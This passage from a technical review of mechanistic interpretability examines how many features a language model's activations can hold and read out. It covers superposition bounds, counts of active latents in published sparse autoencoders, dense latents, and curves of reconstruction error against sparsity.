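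Garg and colleagues proved that the worst-case calculation is essentially right if one fixed set of read-out vectors has to work for every k-sparse input with strengths between −1 and 1. Half of their result is a construction that needs d of order k² log m. Give every direction random entries of +1/√d or −1/√d. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given pair of directions overlaps by more than M with probability at most 2exp(−dM²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs, so if

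d = (2/M²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)),

all overlaps are below M with probability at least 1 − δ. Every read-out is then off by less than kM, and choosing M = ε/k keeps the error below ε.

For d = 2,304, m = 32,768, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this guarantee covers only three active features. The number of stored features, m, has little effect on this limit because it appears only inside a logarithm. With k and ε fixed, m can grow exponentially with d.

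The other half of the result is a lower bound. Whatever A and B are, d must be at least of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k), so no other arrangement does much better. Showing that some feature directions must overlap when d is small would not prove this, because features with overlapping directions can still be read out. Garg and colleagues give an example in which the "cat" and "happy" directions are not perpendicular, but each feature's read-out is perpendicular to the other feature's direction, so both can be read perfectly. They also construct dictionaries in which all the features point in nearly the same direction and all the read-outs in nearly the same other direction, and every feature is still readable. They do this by adding one long vector to every aᵢ and another long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every bᵢ. SAEs likewise have separate encoder and decoder directions for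 each latent, and researchers have wondered which of them is the "true" feature. On this account, a feature can have one direction for writing and another for reading.

The proof must therefore bound the entries of C = BᵀA, where Cᵢⱼ is the response of read-out i to feature j.

When feature i is active alone at strength 1, its read-out must be nearly 1, so the diagonal entries of C are all close to 1. Each row also has fewer than 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in size. If row i had 2k of them, at least k would share a sign, and an input with k of those features active at strength 1 and feature i absent would push read-out i more than the allowed ε away from zero.

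C is a product of matrices that passes through d dimensions, so its rank is at most d. A theorem that Alon proved in 2003 implies that a matrix with n rows, ones on the diagonal and all other entries below η has rank at least of order log n/(η² log(1/η)). Setting η to about ε/k makes this bound k² log n/log k, ignoring ε. If d is smaller than that, some off-diagonal entry of C must exceed ε/k.

A contradiction requires more than one large entry, so Garg and colleagues apply Alon's theorem separately to every group of r = m/(4k + 1) features. Each group then contains an interfering pair. These pairs are the links of a graph whose points are the features. By Turán's theorem, a graph in which every group of r points contains a link must have many links, here enough that some row of C has 2k large entries. The earlier step ruled this out, so d can't be that small.

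The theorem requires ε to be larger than √5·k^(3/2)/√m, so with m = 32,768 and ε = 0.5 it applies for k up to 11. Its constant is unspecified, so it gives a rate of growth but no specific number. Barin-Pacela and colleagues put a million features and k = 100 into both formulas and get 920 dimensions for non-linear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery. They note that a typical model width of 4,096 is well above the first figure and far below the second. Both figures assume constants of one. The constant of 2 from their simulations would raise 920 to about 1,840, still well below 4,096, but the 20,000 has not been checked this way.

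Adding an offset and an activation function to the read-out doesn't lower the order of d needed in the worst case. Garg and colleagues consider features that are either on or off, and require only that ⟨bᵢ, x⟩ exceed some threshold exactly when feature i is on. This still needs d of the same order. Any increasing function of ⟨bᵢ, x⟩ + c that separates on from off implies such a threshold, so the bound also covers a ReLU neuron, which passes positive inputs through and sets negative ones to zero.

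This is a claim about every input, and the average error over inputs can be much smaller. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe two features that share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU reads both almost perfectly, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. If feature strengths are never negative and the two features point in opposite directions, each feature's ReLU outputs zero when only the other is active, so errors occur only when both are active. Rare features are seldom active together, so the average error is tiny, but a worst-case theorem must also cover the inputs where they are.

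### Most tokens instead of every possible input

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves a bound for the typical case. Here the set of active features is fixed first, and the directions are drawn at random without regard to it. The inner product of two random directions has mean zero and variance 1/d. With strengths of at most 1, the interference from k features has variance at most k/d, and Vompa shows that it exceeds t in size with probability at most 2exp(−dt²/(2k)). Adding this probability over all m features and requiring a total of at most δ gives the condition

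d ≥ 2k/((1 − α)²ε²) · ln(2m/δ).

Here α is the share of the error ε that Vompa sets aside for noise, meaning anything in x that isn't a sum of features. Under this condition, d grows as k log m instead of k² log m for fixed ε, α and δ.

For d = 2,304, m = 32,768, ε = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and α close to zero, the logarithm is ln(6,553,600) ≈ 15.7, so k can be at most 2,304 × 0.25/(2 × 15.7) ≈ 18.3. The theorem therefore covers up to 18 active features, compared with three under the worst-case construction with the same dimension and tolerance and a similar random dictionary.

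The difference comes from what each guarantee covers. Under Vompa's theorem, a random dictionary has at most a 1% chance of misreading some feature for any one set of 18 active features. There are about 10⁶⁵ ways to choose 18 features from 32,768, so a particular dictionary could still fail on an enormous number of sets, and someone who inspected it could choose one of them. The guarantee of Garg and colleagues has to cover these sets too. Extending Vompa's argument to every set at once adds the logarithm of the number of sets, roughly k ln(m/k), to ln(2m/δ). Since k multiplies this sum, d again grows as k².

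On ordinary text, no adversary picks a language model's active features, so the typical case seems a better guide than the worst case. Averaged over random dictionaries, at most 1% of tokens would have a readout error. But this holds only if the directions are independent of which features occur together, and training could easily break that independence. Vompa mentions that features such as "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, so each strengthens the reading of the other when both are present. The same overlap would make "Christmas in July" harder to read correctly. Learned directions could therefore work better than random ones for common combinations and worse for rare ones.

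The 18 is a sufficient condition for readout, not an estimate of how many features Gemma 2 2B has active. The theorem doesn't rule out recovering 19 or even 200 active features, and the model may have fewer than 18 to represent at a given token.

Only a little of the caution comes from the probability bound. Vompa also approximates the interference by a normal distribution and checks this against simulations with 40,000 trials per combination of settings (d up to 512, m up to 4,096 and k up to 24). The approximation closely matches the observed failure rate when failures are rare. For the Gemma-sized example, it allows k of about 22 at the same 1% failure rate.

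The tolerance matters much more. Tightening ε from 0.5 to 0.1 brings the certified k below one. If we instead allow an average of one read-out per token, across the whole dictionary, to be off by more than 0.5, the normal approximation allows about 33 active features. At k = 100, about 540 of the 32,768 read-outs would be off by that much, and roughly 270 absent features would look active at a threshold of 0.5, compared with the 100 that are. Any single read-out would still be within 0.5 of the truth 98% of the time, so a neuron that depends on one feature might work well enough, but a list of all the active features made from these read-outs would be mostly wrong.

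Any part of the activation that isn't a sum of features acts as noise. Its variance adds to the variance of the interference, so fewer features can be active and still be read out. The amount of noise that Vompa's theorem allows also shrinks slowly as the dictionary size m grows, in proportion to 1/√(log m).

### If models read features non-linearly

A model has many layers, so it need not rely on a single inner product to read out a feature. Vompa cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that transformers can implement an iterative decoder, in which each step corrects the errors of the last. If trained models do something like this, the compressed-sensing limit would apply, and a model like Gemma 2 2B could have hundreds of features active at once. Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative, and it is unknown how far they use such decoding.

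An SAE's encoder reads features in one step. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear map and one non-linearity can't recover every k-sparse code when d is smaller than m. Earlier positive results for such encoders rely on local or probabilistic assumptions, so they don't contradict the theorem. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) concludes that simple SAEs recover less than compressed sensing allows. If a model packs features more densely than one-step reading permits, its SAE may miscount them by missing some active features and activating latents for absent ones, even if its decoder directions are correct.

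Vompa argues that the linear limit applies to ordinary SAEs because an increasing activation function doesn't help. For ReLU latents, this follows from Garg and colleagues' theorem. The theorem applies less directly to TopK, whose cut-off depends on the other latents, but TopK still ranks latents by one inner product each.

In practice, an SAE's learned directions may be a bigger problem than its encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated synthetic activations and decoded them with FISTA, an iterative algorithm that solves an L1-penalised reconstruction problem for each vector. They tested whether the resulting codes could predict if one feature's strength was above 0.5, on combinations of features absent from the training data. With the true dictionary, accuracy was about 97% even with 10,000 features, so the activations contained the information. But recovery barely improved when they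 kept an SAE's decoder and replaced only its encoder with FISTA, because the SAE's directions were substantially wrong. Classical dictionary learning with FISTA did better at small scale but also failed with 5,000 features, where the cosine similarity between its directions and the true ones was only about 0.25.

They also ran the comparison on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, training a classifier on each method's output for eight text-classification datasets. Classical dictionary learning averaged 95.8% accuracy, a TopK SAE 94.6%, and a linear classifier on the raw activations 95.6%. The raw-activation result suggests that concepts such as sentiment and topic are linearly readable at that layer. But these are broad concepts chosen in advance, so we can infer little from it about the narrow features that probably make up most of a dictionary.

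Vompa's own SAE, IHT-SAE (for "iterative hard thresholding"), keeps the one-step encoder and refines its output. It starts from a TopK code s and computes the part of the activation that the code fails to reconstruct. It then takes each decoder direction's inner product with that remainder and adds a multiple of it to the corresponding latent. It keeps the k largest latents and repeats the process, with step sizes learned in training. Vompa compares IHT-SAE with MP-SAE, a design by Costa and colleagues based on matching pursuit. MP-SAE starts from an empty code, and at each step it picks the latent that best matches what remains of the activation and subtracts that latent's contribution.

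The tests used layer 5 of CLIP, an image model, on pictures of pets, and layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-4B on short stories. Every SAE had k = 32 and four latents per activation dimension. The table gives the share of variance explained and the rise in the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation, averaged over three training runs. The original losses were 1.696 for CLIP and 1.983 for Qwen3-4B.

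| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, rise in loss | Qwen3-4B, variance explained | Qwen3-4B, rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one step | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 iterations | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 iterations | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.9989 | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 iterations | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 iterations | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

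On CLIP, eight iterations of refinement cut the rise in loss by more than half. On Qwen3-4B, four iterations made almost no difference and further iterations increased the loss, while MP-SAE cut the rise by more than half. Vompa attributes this to a few extremely large latent strengths in the language model. Matching pursuit can remove those before selecting smaller features, whereas IHT-SAE adjusts all the latents together. The same outliers probably explain why every SAE accounts for 99.9% of the variance in Qwen3-4B despite large differences in loss.

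These results make it plausible that one-step encoders miss something the language model uses. They don't show how many features are active, because every SAE in the comparison had the same limit of 32 active latents. Each SAE learned its own dictionary, so the gains could come from better directions as well as from better encoding.

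## Observation: how many latents fire in trained sparse autoencoders

The theorems limit how many features can be active, but they don't determine the actual number. One way to estimate it is to run a trained SAE over a large amount of text and count the latents that fire on each activation. Most published values of this count, called L0, lie between 10 and 300, for models whose dimension d runs from a few hundred to perhaps 12,000. This range is weak evidence about the models, because the people who trained the SAEs chose nearly all of these values, either directly or through a sparsity penalty.

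### The published values

An early rule of thumb put the number of active latents at 20 to 100 per token for most models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) reported a higher figure for Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper's three SAEs, trained on the model's middle layer, had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the widest SAE, 65% of the latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million live ones. Anthropic has not published the model's dimension. The online commentary *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* gives outsiders' guesses of about 8,200, by analogy with Llama 70B, and 12,000, by analogy with GPT-3.

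In a study from the same year, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. The study has no single L0 because the researchers varied the number of active latents. They fitted a formula that predicts an SAE's loss from that number and the width of the dictionary.

Outside researchers had no access to either model's activations, but open suites of SAEs for other models soon appeared. Google's *Gemma Scope* covered every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B with JumpReLU SAEs. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covered Llama 3.1 8B with 256 TopK SAEs, trained at two widths on four sites in each of the model's 32 layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended Google's suite to the five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

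The table covers SAEs on the residual stream. A dash means that no single figure describes the group.

| Model and source | d | Layers | Latents | SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | What fixed L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues | undisclosed | middle | 1M, 4M, 34M | ReLU with L1 penalty | under 300 | at least 65% | penalty coefficient of 5 |
| GPT-4, Gao and colleagues | undisclosed | about five-sixths of the way through | 128K, 1M, 16M | TopK | the chosen k | – | set by hand |
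| Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma Scope | 2,304 and 3,584 | every layer | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU | – | – | penalty coefficient |
| Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues, released SAEs | 4,096 | every layer | 32K, 128K | TopK | 50 | roughly 65–75% at layers 7, 15 and 23 | set by hand |
| Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues, comparison SAEs | 4,096 | 7, 15, 23 | 32K, 128K | ReLU with L1 penalty | about 150 | similar or lower | penalty coefficient |
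| Gemma 3, five sizes, McDougall and colleagues | 640 to 5,376 | every layer | 16K, 256K | JumpReLU | 10, 100 | – | set by hand, through a penalty with a target |
| Gemma 3, five sizes, McDougall and colleagues | 640 to 5,376 | four per model | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU | 10, 50, 150 | – | set by hand, through a penalty with a target |
| Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 2,304 | 12 | 32,768 | BatchTopK | 10 to at least 2,000 | – | set by hand |
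| Qwen3-4B, Vompa | 2,560 | 18 | 10,240 | TopK | 32 | 99.9% | set by hand |

We can't rank these SAEs by the variance column. A few extreme latent strengths probably account for the 99.9% on Qwen3-4B. He and colleagues compute explained variance by dividing the squared error by the activation's squared length rather than by its spread around the mean. If a layer's activations have a large mean, an SAE can score well by learning that mean as its constant offset, even if no latents fire.

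### What the trainers chose

Researchers choose the L0 of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs before training. He et al. used 50 at every layer and both widths. They started training with 4,096 latents firing, as many as the model has dimensions, and lowered the number to 50 over the first tenth of the run. Without this, some latents stayed idle until halfway through training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on a single layer of Gemma 2 2B at settings from 10 to at least 2,000. Training produced an SAE at every setting, so the existence of one with an L0 of 50 is not evidence that the model has 50 features active.

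Under a sparsity penalty, L0 is a result of training and a limited kind of measurement. The L1 penalty's cut-off is λ/2, and Templeton and colleagues used λ = 5, so latents weaker than about 2.5 don't fire. They rescale the activations so that the average squared length equals the activation dimension d, which outside guesses put between 8,200 and 12,000. A latent at the cut-off accounts for 2.5² = 6.25 units of squared length, which is less than 0.1% of the average if those guesses are right. Their reported L0 of "fewer than 300" is then roughly the number of directions in their dictionary that exceed the cut-off on an average token. A larger λ would have raised the cut-off and lowered the count.

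The researchers chose a loss coefficient of 5 because SAEs that reached a low loss with it tended to have interpretable latents and to do better on other measures, including L0. They also write that they have little confidence that this loss is the best guide. Some latents fire without closely matching the text. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge fires strongly on mentions of the bridge and more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions, and each weak firing counts as one active latent.

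JumpReLU SAEs that penalize the number of active latents have a similar cut-off. When a latent of strength t fires, it lowers the squared error by t² and adds λ to the penalty, so firing reduces the total loss only if t is above √λ. The trainer of a Gemma Scope SAE chooses λ, which determines how many latents fire.

The two Llama rows of the table show how much the count depends on the training method. He and colleagues trained L1 and TopK SAEs on the same layers with all other settings equal. The L1 SAEs used about 150 latents per token, while the TopK SAEs used 50 and reconstructed the activations equally well or better. The two kinds of SAE learned similar directions, and GPT-4o rated samples of their latents about equally interpretable. He and colleagues suggest that TopK avoids the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty and removes weakly firing latents. That may explain the gap, but it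 leaves open whether the roughly 100 additional latents in the L1 SAEs were noise or faint features of the model.

Gemma Scope 2 has a penalty that works more like a dial. McDougall and colleagues pick a target T and add

λ(2/T)(L0 − T)²

to the loss. This is zero at the target and grows on both sides of it. An ordinary penalty can only push the number of active latents down, but this one also pushes it up when too few fire. As they write the formula, L0 is the count at each token. If the training code follows it literally, the average penalty is proportional to the squared gap between the mean count and T, plus the variance of the count. SAEs trained this way would then be under pressure to use a similar number of latents on every token, whatever the text.

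The model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* groups the SAEs for the 4B chat model by L0 into small (10 to 20), medium (30 to 60) and large (60 to 150). The exact L0 of each SAE is in its configuration file.

### SAEs on Neuronpedia

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked at every SAE that is on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, and has an L0 listed in SAELens, a software library for training and loading SAEs. Most had an L0 below 100, including SAEs for large models. They think this is too low, based on their own experiments with Gemma.

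The survey is good evidence about practice, with two qualifications. It counts individual SAEs, so Llama Scope, a suite that covers every layer, adds 256 entries with the same L0, while a careful study that releases a single SAE adds one. It also covers only SAEs that people have released and listed, so it leaves out the SAEs for the proprietary Claude 3 Sonnet, which have some of the higher values in the table.

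Many projects probably report similar numbers of active latents because each new suite has to be comparable with the last. A shared convention would produce the same histogram of these counts whether the typical activation had 30 features or 1,000.

### Variation within one suite

Even if trainers choose the average number of active latents, differences between layers, widths and tokens might still reveal something about the model, but many of these differences can't be seen in the published suites.

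Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2 use the same L0 settings for shallow and deep layers, so L0 can't show whether deeper layers hold more features at once, and only reconstruction error can vary. Using the same sparsity penalty coefficient for every layer's raw activations would let L0 vary, but much of that variation would come from the activations' scale. McDougall and colleagues note that typical activation length can differ by orders of magnitude between sites. More latents would exceed a fixed cut-off in a layer with longer vectors, even if it represented the same features. Trainers of large suites therefore usually rescale the activations first.

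Gemma Scope 2 also includes crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but use one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several layers. Their targets are 50 and 150 active latents for four layers together, the same as for an SAE on one layer. That could be reasonable if most features persist from layer to layer, but otherwise the crosscoder has far fewer active latents to represent each layer.

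Llama Scope uses 50 active latents per token for dictionaries of both 32,768 and 131,072 latents, so the average latent fires on 0.15% of tokens in the narrow SAEs and 0.04% in the wide ones. The wide dictionary contains new and more specific directions. At layer 15, He and colleagues found a latent that fires only on Brexit, while the closest one in the narrow dictionary covers historical movements in general. In the toy model of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the right L0 was lower for an SAE too narrow to hold all the features. If real models behave the same way, 50 can't be the right L0 for both widths.

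A trainer can fix the average number of active latents and still leave the count for each token free, so the variation between tokens is less a product of the trainer's choices than the average is. The BatchTopK SAEs of Bussmann et al. used anywhere from one latent to more than 80 per token. TopK SAEs use the same number of latents for every token during training. He et al. introduce variation afterwards by replacing the TopK rule with a threshold, chosen so that 50 latents fire on average. They also exclude start- and end-of-text tokens from training. The start token activates very few latents, so the average depends slightly on whether it is counted.

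The threshold allowed He and colleagues to study how L0 changes with position in the text. They had trained their SAEs on passages of at most 1,024 tokens, and they tested two from layer 15 on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. L0 rose from 50 to 55, and in the last 1,024 tokens the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data. The increase in L0 is consistent with the finding of Lubana and colleagues that activations vary in more independent ways as context accumulates, but it is hard to interpret. The SAEs had never seen activations from so far into a document, and the higher error suggests that they lacked directions for some of what those activations contained. They could have missed new features or fired spurious latents on unfamiliar input.

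He and colleagues also applied their SAEs to the chat version of the model, using chat data. They saw no significant rise in L0 or in the damage to the model's predictions, except with the SAEs on the last layer. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions thus seems to leave the number of directions above a given threshold about the same at most layers.

### Dense latents

An average also hides how unevenly latents share the work. If latent i fires on a fraction pᵢ of all tokens, then

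L0 = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ.

A latent that fires on 30% of tokens adds 0.3 to L0, as much as 300 latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens. Many SAEs have a small group of latents that fire very often, and for some time it was unclear whether these *dense latents* represent anything or are a by-product of training.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Most of its analysis uses the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. At layer 25, the last, it reports 21 dense latents of one type, which make up 20% of the dense latents there. That implies about 105 dense latents, or 0.6% of the dictionary. Since each fires on at least a tenth of tokens, together they add at least 10 to L0, and possibly several times more, because some dense latents fire on as many as half of all tokens. In an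 SAE with an L0 of 100, they would account for at least a tenth of the latents active on an average token.

The share is probably smaller elsewhere in the model. Sun and colleagues find that the fraction of dense latents is nearly constant from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. It also spikes in the first few layers, but only among latents not far above the 10% cut-off.

L0 limits the number of dense latents. In Llama Scope, where L0 is 50, fewer than 500 latents can fire on more than 10% of tokens, because 500 such latents would average more than 50 active per token on their own. He and colleagues aimed to keep these latents below 2% of the dictionary, which is 655 latents for the narrow SAEs and four times as many for the wide ones, so choosing an L0 of 50 guaranteed in advance that they would meet this target.

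### Evidence that dense latents reflect the model

In their main experiment, Sun and colleagues tested whether training creates dense latents regardless of the data. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from every activation, and trained a new SAE on what was left. If the training procedure were the cause, dense latents should have appeared again in other directions, but almost none did. As a control, they removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents, and the new SAE had dense latents as before. They got the same result with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training doesn't remove dense latents, since their number stabilizes early.

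Many dense latents also come in *antipodal pairs*, whose directions are almost exactly opposite. Sun and colleagues compare each latent with every other latent, multiply the cosine similarity of their encoder directions by that of their decoder directions, and take the largest product as the latent's score. A score near 1 means that some other latent has nearly identical or nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions, and they confirmed that the high scores come from opposites. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. The pattern holds for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs and for both GPT-2 and Gemma. Because latent activations can't be negative, an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be either positive or negative.

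They then looked for what these lines represent and found several types:

- Position latents follow the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. The first two kinds are common before layer 10, and the third appears throughout the model.
- Some latents in the early layers fire on words that carry meaning (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs).
- Context-binding latents, in the middle layers, stand for different ideas in different texts. One pair at layer 12 seems to separate casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.
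- Nullspace latents lie partly in directions that have little direct effect on which word the model predicts next. They account for 40% of the dense latents at layer 25.
- Alphabet latents, the 21 mentioned above, raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a given letter. One for R fires on 16% of tokens.
- One pair lies close to the direction in which activations vary most.

Interventions support two of these descriptions. When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one nullspace pair from the activations, the model's predictions became more certain. The effect shrank when they froze the rescaling step that follows, which suggests the model uses this direction to adjust its confidence through that step.

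For the context-binding pairs, they pushed the activation towards one latent or the other and let the model continue the text. A second language model then judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. It rated only 2 to 5% of cases unclear for the best pairs when the examples came from the same text, but 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. The push therefore had a specific effect, but its meaning depended on the surrounding text.

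### Dense latents and the count of active features

The ablation is strong evidence that the residual stream has a subspace that is active on a large share of tokens, but weaker evidence that each dense latent matches one feature. Sun and colleagues concede that the latents may span the right subspace but point in different directions from the features. Dense features occur together so often that a rotated set of directions can also reconstruct the activations, and the sparsity constraint hardly favours one set over the other. They also suspect that some dense latents are noisy sums of sparse features, and they could explain fewer than half of the dense latents.

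L0 is a poor count of these features even where their interpretation is clear. A pair of latents that tracks position in the sentence uses two dictionary entries to represent one quantity. That quantity has a value at every token, so Sun and colleagues study the activation's projection onto the line rather than the latent's output. Each latent fires only when the projection is far enough to its side. If each fires on 35% of tokens, the pair adds 0.7 to the average L0, although the model represents the quantity at every token.

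Other dense latents may not belong in the count. A direction that sets the model's confidence doesn't represent a property of the text, so it falls outside the usual definition of a feature. A context-binding direction does represent something about the text, but what it represents changes with the context, so one could count the direction once or count each idea it has represented.

It may be better to count active features separately in the subspace spanned by the dense latents, much as the ablation treated it separately, and in the rest of the activation space. The 105 or so dense latents at layer 25 span at most 105 of the 2,304 dimensions, and perhaps only half as many if most of them are in pairs that share a line. If every one of these lines carried a signal at every token, the dense count would be about 50 to 100 at this layer, while the same latents might add as little as 10 to L0.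 The dictionary-learning theorems fit the rest of the space better, because most of them assume that each feature is active on only a small share of samples.

Some trainers instead try to prevent dense latents from forming. McDougall and colleagues add a second penalty to Gemma Scope 2 on latents that fire often, while Sun and colleagues argue against such penalties because the signals dense latents carry are real. An SAE that can't use a dense latent has to leave the signal in its reconstruction error or spread it over many rarer latents. Since the target fixes the total number of active latents, each of these rarer latents would displace another when it fires.

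## Observation: the curve of reconstruction error against sparsity

The L0 of a single SAE mostly reflects the settings chosen for training, but comparing a series of SAEs trained on the same activations might help estimate the number of active features. Suppose every activation contained exactly 50 features. An SAE limited to 40 active latents would miss some of them, and one allowed 60 would have ten more than it needed, so reconstruction error should stop falling once L0 reaches 50. Researchers routinely plot this error against L0, but usually to compare SAE designs rather than to count features.

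### How researchers make the curve

Researchers train several SAEs on one layer of a language model that differ only in sparsity. They vary either the penalty coefficient λ or, for TopK SAEs, the number of latents kept, written K from here on to distinguish it from k, the number of features active in the data. Each SAE gives one point on the curve, with L0 on the horizontal axis and a measure of reconstruction error on the vertical axis.

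The simplest measure is squared error. Gao and colleagues divide it by the error of always predicting the average activation, so 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than the average. The alternative is to run the language model with the reconstruction in place of the real activation and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. Many papers report this as "loss recovered", which compares the increase in loss with the increase from setting the activation to zero. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream worsens the model's predictions so much that even a poor SAE scores well. Their SAE with 16 million latents recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, but GPT-4 running on those reconstructions predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

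SAEs with the same squared error can differ in how much they damage the language model's predictions. At the same L0 and squared error, TopK SAEs did less damage than other designs. Squared error also depends on the coordinates. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) considers the final step that turns a model's hidden state into scores for the next token, which amplifies some directions more than others. If one direction has a gain of 10 and another a gain of 1, equal squared errors in the two differ by a factor of 100 in the scores. An SAE trained on coordinates without these gains may reconstruct the low-gain directions better and still have a larger total error in the scores. Leaving out the same group of features could therefore add negligible error by one measure and sizeable error by another.

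### Ranking SAE designs

One SAE design beats another on this plot if it has lower error at every L0. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, used this comparison to argue for a new encoder. To avoid the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty, a Gated SAE uses one path to select which latents fire and another to estimate their strengths, and applies the penalty only to the selection path.

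"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" compares Gated and ordinary SAEs trained with several values of λ on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. A Gated SAE can take 50% more compute to train, so the ordinary SAEs had 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. The Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss at every L0 and needed about half as many firing latents for comparable fidelity. People who rated latents without knowing the SAE type found the two kinds about equally interpretable.

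As with the L1 and TopK SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, the L0 needed to reach a given error depends on the SAE design as well as the language model. It is therefore only an upper limit on the number of active latents in the sparsest code with that error. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain why this limit may be loose. Penalties that are easy to optimise, such as L1, can leave many more non-zero latents than necessary, while penalties closer to a true count of non-zero latents trap training in poor solutions. Their hybrid of an SAE and a variational autoencoder, which adds noise to its latents during training, found sparser codes for language-model activations without raising the error.

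The sparsest accurate code is not necessarily the code the model uses, either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built synthetic data on which an SAE with the correct dictionary scores worse than one with a wrong dictionary. The next section covers this experiment with the other controlled tests.

Training also adds noise to the curves. At some sites in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, the loss recovered did not rise steadily with L0, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues attributed to difficulties in training the SAEs. A small bend at one site could have the same cause.

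### A formula for the curve

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the normalised squared error of TopK SAEs on GPT-4, with K from 32 to 512. For an SAE with n latents, of which K are active,

L(n, K) = exp(α + β₁ ln K + β₂ ln n + γ ln K ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln K),

where α = −0.50, β₁ = 0.26, β₂ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085.

For n = 131,072 and K = 32, ln n is about 11.78 and ln K about 3.47. The first exponent is −0.500 + 0.901 − 0.200 − 1.715 = −1.514, so the first term is 0.220. The second exponent is −1.32 − 0.295 = −1.615, so the second term is 0.199. The predicted error is their sum, 0.419, so the SAE should explain about 58% of the variance.

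The first term shrinks slowly as the SAE gets wider. At K = 32 it falls as n to the power −0.163, so halving it takes about 70 times as many latents. The second term doesn't depend on n. Gao and colleagues call it the irreducible loss, the error that would remain however wide the SAE became. At K = 32 it is already almost half of the total. They hadn't initially expected it to be above zero, and one explanation they offer is that activations contain some unstructured noise.

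The error is "irreducible" only in the fitted curve, since an infinitely wide SAE would leave no error at all. But covering a space of thousands of dimensions densely enough for that would take an astronomical number of latents, so no one training an SAE will ever see the error fall below the fitted floor for this reason.

### Curves for data with a known count

To see what a bend would look like, suppose an SAE has the right dictionary, the feature directions are perpendicular, and the SAE keeps the K strongest features of each activation. The error is then the share of the activation's squared length that belongs to the dropped features. The table gives this error for four kinds of data, along with the error from the GPT-4 formula for an SAE with 131,072 latents.

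| K | 100 features, equal strength | 100 features, strengths spread evenly from weak to strong | 100 strong features (80% of squared length) and 1,000 weak ones | 100 equal features (80%) and dense noise | GPT-4 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 64 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 128 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 256 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
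| 512 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

When the features have equal strengths, the error falls in a straight line and reaches zero at K = 100, with a sharp corner there. When the strengths vary, the last features to enter are so weak that leaving them out barely increases the error. The SAE already explains 95% of the variance by K = 64, and on linear axes the curve would flatten toward zero with no visible corner at K = 100. A logarithmic error axis would still show the drop at K = 100.

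With a weak group added, the curve again has a corner at 100, even though 1,100 features are active. The corner marks the gap between strong and weak features, not the total number of active features. Without such a gap, the curve may have no corner. For example, if the squared strength of the i-th strongest feature is proportional to i^−(1+s), the error after K features falls roughly as K^−s, which is a straight line on log-log axes.

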